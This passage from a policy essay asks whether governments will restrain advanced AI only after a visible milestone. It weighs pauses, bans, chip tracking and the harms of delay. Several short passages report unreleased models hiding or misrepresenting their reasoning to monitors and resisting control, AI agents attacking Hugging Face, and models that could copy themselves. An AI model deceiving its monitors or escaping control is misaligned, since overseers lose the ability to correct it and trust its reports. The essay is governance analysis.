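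When OpenAI described these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold and many projects involving Astra remained suspended. OpenAI had isolated its test environments more strictly and introduced a system that monitors models as they work. If the system raises a serious alarm and staff cannot show within thirty minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

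These measures limited training, which neither the government nor the open letters had done. But Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued throughout. The pause also applied to only one company, as Paul Berg's had applied to only one laboratory. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed it and argued that laboratories needed enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a delay of a particular length. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guaranteed they would take that time. Several senior people responsible for safety or ethics had recently left OpenAI.

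By mid-November, OpenAI had released Astra to customers as GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models. The threshold delayed the model by weeks or months and led to better security, which is roughly what such a policy is meant to do.

### Amodei's three steps

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) described it as a request for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

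Amodei went further in September, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. The reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei said that recursive self-improvement had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Amodei also wrote that the idea of a pause had made little sense in 2023, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

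The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would be legally difficult and need government support.
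3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company is keeping its promises, but they do not slow training. Only the second and third steps limit progress, and they depend on competitors and governments. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so even the complete plan is less restrictive than the 2023 letter's proposal.

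The first step has gone ahead. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received this kind of access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Both arrangements depend on the companies' consent.

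There has been less progress on the third step. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Neither government has accepted a limit on training or release as a result.

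### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the definitions would cover systems already in use. Poorly drafted cloning bans had a similar problem with overly broad definitions.

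Congress has not passed the bill, which would be the first American statute to limit training directly. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek.

### Anthropic reaches a threshold

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold that is met if AI has sped up the company's research enough, or if the company expects it to. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market flotation that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed the required speed-up with its current models.

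This is unusual, because most restrictions in the six historical cases came only after someone had obtained the result. A threshold that includes expected results can take effect earlier. But this one did not require Anthropic to stop training, because the company had dropped its commitment to pause nine months before. The revised policy relies mainly on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, it would have had to pause or openly break its promise.

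The table pairs the main milestones with the responses to them.

| Milestone | Response | Time between them | What the response limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 released, March 2023 | Open letter calling for a pause | 8 days | Neither |
| No single milestone | Statement against superintelligence, October 2025 | Not applicable | Neither |
| Mythos announced, April 2026 | Executive order, 2 June | About 2 months | Neither |
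| Jailbreak of Fable 5 reported, June 2026 | Export controls on two models, 12 June | Less than 2 weeks | Release, for 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 ready for launch, June 2026 | Limited preview at the government's request | None | Release, for about 12 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Weeks | Training, for 2 weeks |
| Astra's test results, August 2026 | Slower development and stricter security | Days at most | Training and release |
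| Hugging Face attack and faster progress, summer 2026 | Amodei's essay, September | About 2 months | Neither |
| AI-accelerated progress, expected by November 2026 | Anthropic's declaration that it had met its threshold | Not applicable | Neither |

These responses came much faster than most of those in the historical cases, where binding restrictions typically took years. One reason is that they required no new laws. The Commerce Department used its existing powers, and OpenAI could stop its own work without anyone's permission. The restrictions were also far shorter and narrower. Government action affected only release, and the only limits on training were ones that companies set for themselves and could lift whenever they chose.

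### Stronger models inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell, and many of their employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported this on 24 November, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

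The sources were anonymous, and their accounts of the tests are hard to check. But there is public evidence that the models are strong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Employees disagree about what to do. Some think researchers will find a way to control the models. Others want the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps selling only the models' output in fields such as science and mathematics. A third group thinks the companies should stop training new models. Several employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety.

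An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, which is a limit on training, though apparently a temporary one.

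The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point about internal models, because the agents responsible ran on models that OpenAI had not released. A rule that applied only to release would not have prevented it. Holding models back also makes milestones harder to see. The public learned about Dolly from a scientific paper in 1997, but a company can now find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. Outsiders then depend on the company, its evaluators or its employees to tell them.

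## Can advanced AI be restrained only after a visible milestone?

Many people doubt that any government will seriously limit advanced AI until something alarming has happened in public. Some of them conclude that it is better to prepare for that moment than to ask for limits now. Their argument has four premises:

1. Societies restricted earlier dangerous technologies only after someone had demonstrated them.
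2. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that affected the timing.
3. The milestone will be visible to the people who could restrict AI.
4. A restriction adopted after the milestone will still work.

Premises 1 and 2, which are historical, support a forecast that restriction will come late. The advice to wait also depends on premises 3 and 4. If governments act only after a milestone and the restriction then fails, the forecast is a reason to push for earlier limits.

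### Which milestone the history points to

In all six historical cases, the first restriction came after a demonstration of at least a distant proxy for the feared development, but in most of them it came before the feared development itself. The claim that societies restrict a technology only after a visible milestone is therefore true if a proxy, such as a cloned sheep, counts as the milestone, but mostly false if only the feared development, such as a cloned baby, counts. There have already been proxy demonstrations of several AI dangers, including the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. If a proxy is enough, AI has already reached the milestone, and the history gives no reason to wait for another.

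A defender of the argument could reply that governments must need a bigger shock, because the milestones of 2026 led only to brief or narrow limits. That may be a fair reading of present politics, but the six cases do not support it. Only the rule on supersonic flight clearly waited for a full demonstration. People also remember these six technologies because somebody restricted them, so the cases cannot show that restraint before a demonstration is impossible. Biologists have since held back from making mirror bacteria, though the ability to make them may be decades away.

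### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

Most of the six technologies had little commercial or military value when people restricted them. AI has a great deal of both.

| Feature | The six cases | Advanced AI | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Few companies depended on the technology yet | Companies already sell it on a large scale | Harder |
| Military value | Modest for the activities that the rules covered | Possibly decisive | Harder |
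| Breadth of use | Mostly narrow | Software, science, business and private life | Harder |
| Number of actors | From a few aircraft makers to any competent biology laboratory | A few leading companies, mostly American and Chinese | Easier, for now |
| Traceable equipment | Little, apart from aircraft | Thousands of specialised chips for training | Easier for training, harder for use |

Profit makes restriction harder both before and after a milestone. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects restriction to get harder still as the economy and the armed forces come to depend on AI and as AI companies gain political influence. Investors are also paying for data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development.

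Another problem is that AI's usefulness and danger are linked. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, notes that private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons, and that a more powerful AI system is directly more dangerous. Negotiators were able to ban blinding lasers without banning rangefinders, because a rangefinder does not have to blind anyone to be useful. Separating useful AI research from dangerous AI research is much harder.

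AI's dependence on chips is the difference that most favours restraint. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, according to Barnett. A few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also sees this as an important source of leverage for governments, and in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) he mentions ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, and TSMC, which makes the chips. Biologists in 1974 had no such bottleneck, since Cohen and Boyer's method needed only ordinary laboratory supplies. But smugglers and lawful exporters are spreading AI chips to more places, and researchers are learning to train models across many small sites.

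We cannot tell from these differences whether restrictions on AI will come earlier or later than in the six cases. High demand makes any restriction less likely, but the chips would make a restriction easier to enforce, especially before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

### Asilomar as a precedent

People who want scientists to restrain AI often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. The Future of Life Institute held an AI conference at Asilomar in January 2017 that produced a list of principles for developing AI safely. The comparison is useful in one respect, because the biologists acted on an argument and a proxy demonstration before any harm had occurred.

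In other respects the biologists had an easier task. Their field was small, most of the pause ended quickly, and a government agency could soon make their rules a condition of its grants. They could also make experiments safer by using weakened bacteria and still learn what they wanted to. AI developers can test a model in an isolated computer system, but customers pay for models that can act in the outside world.

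The present state of AI is closer to the later history of recombinant DNA, when several groups were competing to produce insulin and one of them broke the NIH rules. AI companies are already in a similar competition.

### Who would notice the milestone

AI models improve in many steps rather than through a single event like Dolly's birth. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, a British entrepreneur describes this progress as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything." Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or exactly what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. Governments might therefore pass a point of no return and learn of it only afterwards.

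Even a threshold that a company defined in advance can be hard to recognise. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets if it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That range is too wide to show whether the rate had doubled.

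Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Four days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met.

Outsiders could not easily decide who was right. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. More access would have helped outsiders but might not have settled the question.

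Tests also become less useful as models improve. In January, METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that its test set had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, on which models have had mixed results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. A government might therefore act too early if it watched only coding scores, or too late if it waited for models to show good judgement in every field.

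AI companies may struggle to notice when they reach a milestone. OpenAI could not be sure whether Astra had reached its Critical level. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had since dismantled the team that assessed such thresholds. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

People may also get used to each advance. Amodei points out that the attack on Hugging Face was easy to dismiss. If a slightly worse incident follows every few months, none of them may seem like a turning point. But there is little evidence for this, and people could also grow more alarmed over time, especially if many lose their jobs to AI.

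Officials can act on a milestone that the public doesn't see, as long as they see it themselves. Companies can keep their strongest models internal, so Barnett wants developers to report capabilities and incidents to the government. Governments could also give whistleblowers legal protection and place resident inspectors at AI companies, like those at American nuclear plants. Such measures could make the third premise much more plausible, but governments would have to adopt them before the milestone.

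### After a dangerous model exists

Barnett's main objection to waiting is that a trained model is much harder to control than a training run. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe or substantially help build another model that could. He includes models that someone could modify to do either.

A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights of the biggest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. During training, a company spreads copies across many chips and regularly saves intermediate versions. If it later deleted the model, it could not prove to a rival government that no copy remained. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

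Running a model takes far less equipment than training it. A cluster of a few chips may be enough, so inspectors would have to watch small computer rooms as well as the largest data centres. If someone stole or published the weights, stopping the model's use could become practically impossible. A model that could copy itself and obtain its own computing power would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and doubts that even these would be sure to work.

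Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI; training a dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can run on its own |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power |
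| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the concern about copying is persuasive. A copied model may be even worse than a published method for altering bird flu, because following the method still takes a virologist's skill, whereas a working model does much of the work itself.

The objection is decisive against waiting for a full demonstration, but less decisive against waiting for a proxy, such as a limited incident caused by a weaker model. After such an incident, governments can still stop developers from training a stronger model. OpenAI still controlled the models that attacked Hugging Face. Some dangers also depend on how many copies of a model are running, and a thief with a few chips could run far fewer copies of a large model than OpenAI could.

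Barnett's broad definition complicates his plan, which would let people keep using existing models because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If AI already accounts for much of the acceleration at Anthropic, some existing models may be close to meeting the definition. Governments would then have to monitor how people use them, which is much more intrusive.

A milestone might also persuade governments to race. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* argues that the best outcomes require the American government to be very alert to advanced AI, but that some of the worst occur when it is almost as alert. Officials who had just seen what AI could do might want to get it before their rivals. Several European governments reacted this way to aircraft, turning against a ban on aerial bombing as flight improved.

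### When extra time is most useful

Amodei gives the best reason for not having stopped earlier. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because nobody could say how to use the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying how such behaviour might go wrong in those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes an older version of the argument, that safety research is probably most productive just before someone builds the dangerous system.

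This is plausible for research on models' behaviour. Researchers learned about cooperation between agents from the OpenAI agents' message board, and could hardly have learned the same from GPT-4. It is less plausible for laws, inspections and treaties, which take years to arrange and do not depend on having an advanced model to study. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the very slow tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. If he is right that institutions move slowly, governments could have used the time after 2023 even if safety researchers could not.

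Amodei's argument could also be used to postpone a slowdown every year, because each year's models will be more informative than the last. He proposes slowing down before models reach "critical levels of capability", which avoids this problem only if people recognise those levels in time. He also runs a company that a pause in 2023 would have held back, though this does not make the argument wrong.

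Amodei and Barnett are partly answering different questions. Amodei asks when a slowdown would teach researchers most, and Barnett asks when governments could still enforce one. One could consistently argue that governments should have started tracking chips in 2023 and that developers should slow down only now.

### How far AI could advance during a historical lag

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/3.6) over a historical lag of *L* months.

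The example below starts from a task that takes a skilled person 24 hours, slightly shorter than the longest task the best public models could complete that month. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Historical lag | Months | Doublings | Growth | Resulting task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing paper to the scientists' letter | 8 | 2.2 | About 5 times | Nearly 3 working weeks |
| He Jiankui's announcement to China's criminal law taking effect | 27 | 7.5 | About 180 times | About 2 working years |
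| Bird flu results to the US funding pause | 37 | 10.3 | About 1,240 times | About 15 working years |

The Chinese lag runs from 25 November 2018 to 1 March 2021, when the law came into force. In the American case, the viruses did not improve by themselves while officials deliberated, but if AI kept to its present trend, a rule that took 37 months would apply to systems very different from those that prompted it.

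The calculation is an illustration, because the doubling time has changed before. METR's January figures implied that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period studied, but every 130.8 days since 2023. At the slower rate, 37 months would contain fewer than six doublings, and the time horizon would grow about 53 times instead of 1,240. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then use a large share of computing power and could not keep growing as fast. The slowdown had not happened by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The trend could also speed up. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

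Task length is also an imperfect guide to danger. METR's estimate mostly covers software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and models remain weaker at work that depends on judgement. A system that can do a fifteen-year programming task half the time might still be poor at choosing what to research, and a much less capable system might be dangerous if it were good at hacking. The historical lags are not fixed either. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in less than two weeks, about an eighth of the time task length takes to double, because it used powers it already had.

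### Prohibit, wait or prepare

People who take the risks seriously disagree about what governments should do before any further milestone. Some want a prohibition as soon as possible. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti also argues, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

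Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a similar case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. Browne says that leading AI scientists have no such reassurance, and no way in sight to control an AI more intelligent than people. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then form a coalition for a global ban.

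MIRI has drafted a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. The agreement would work as follows:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be free.
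- Owners would have to keep any large cluster of chips in a monitored facility. The limit is the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- The coalition would use sanctions against countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

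Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as their proposed limit would allow. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power each year. People could still use existing models. The halt might last for decades, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

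The case for waiting is that an early rule may stop the wrong thing, and that delaying the technology has drawbacks. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it, Marketing AI Institute reports. Ball thinks a ban that ends once there is proof of safety would lead governments to set up an approved institution to build the technology, which he calls "the worst possible way" to do so. This is a good objection to a ban with no plan for ending it, but a weaker one to a ban that lasts for a fixed period or allows safety research on less capable models.

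Evidence of danger can come before an accident. Under the scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed, a failed test would be enough to start a pause. Such a plan depends on tests that people trust, and on companies keeping their promise to pause even when it loses them money.

Carlsmith and Barnett want governments to build the means of restriction now and decide later whether to use them. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". Barnett recommends several steps that he considers fairly cheap:

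- Locate existing chips, act against smuggling, and require new chips to report where they are.
- Sell small users access to computing over the internet instead of the chips themselves.
- Keep chip manufacturing in a few countries.
- Develop monitors that can tell whether a chip is training a model or only running one.
- Start exchanging information with China about data centres and AI capabilities.

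This position overlaps with the case for prohibition, and Barnett helped to write MIRI's draft treaty. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping as an "Off Switch", which they expect governments to need for an eventual halt. Someone who doubts a halt will be needed can still support the switch. Employees of the leading AI companies took this view in July 2026, when they wrote in a statement that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The AI Futures Project goes further and proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

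Preparation is probably the easiest of these policies to defend under uncertainty, because tracking chips is a small burden compared with a halt or a catastrophe. But it also requires governments to act before the milestone, and if the original argument is right, they won't. MIRI's Malo Bourgon conceded to Canadian members of parliament that the political will to stop AI development was missing, but asked for the capability to have that option, according to openparliament.ca. Governments have a better record with such modest requests than with bans on profitable products. But they might build the capability to stop AI development and then never agree on when to use it.

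### The costs of early restraint

A restriction on AI delays its benefits and might become less effective over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer pauses, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power would need log₂ 10, or about 3.3, halvings to catch up, which is about 27 months. A project with a hundredth would need about 53 months. A pause might slow the improvement in algorithms, since researchers need computing power for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

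People would also die waiting for cures that safe AI might have produced. Carlsmith puts the average yearly risk of death at about 0.75% and the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would only need to reduce the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. He thinks early safety research could easily achieve that for some years. The conclusion depends on how fast the research progresses, which nobody has measured, and on how much weight people give to future generations.

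Carlsmith worries most that restraint would concentrate power. A national regulator can approve aircraft without building any, and a domestic AI regulator could work the same way. Rival countries, however, have no neutral inspector whom both would trust with their secrets. They might have to share their most valuable algorithms or merge their projects, or one country might become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Officials would also need intrusive surveillance to find secret research. Even a national government could abuse the power to stop AI, as the dispute over Anthropic's models suggested.

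Cautious countries may lose ground to less cautious ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and they acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint too often dismiss the danger that an authoritarian government could gain lasting dominance. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that leads in AI do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. This weakens the case for dropping safety rules to gain a few months, but if AI begins to improve itself quickly, even a short lead could matter.

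Restraint can be rational even between rivals. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country rushes to superintelligence and gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the country values extinction at 0 and a world that it leads at 1. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared future, so the country should hold back if it values a shared future at more than about 0.56. If it expects the rival to rush, it should rush too, because coming second is worth at most 0.4. Both countries could therefore settle on restraint or on racing, depending on what each expects of the other. A government that did not believe in the danger would rush in either case.
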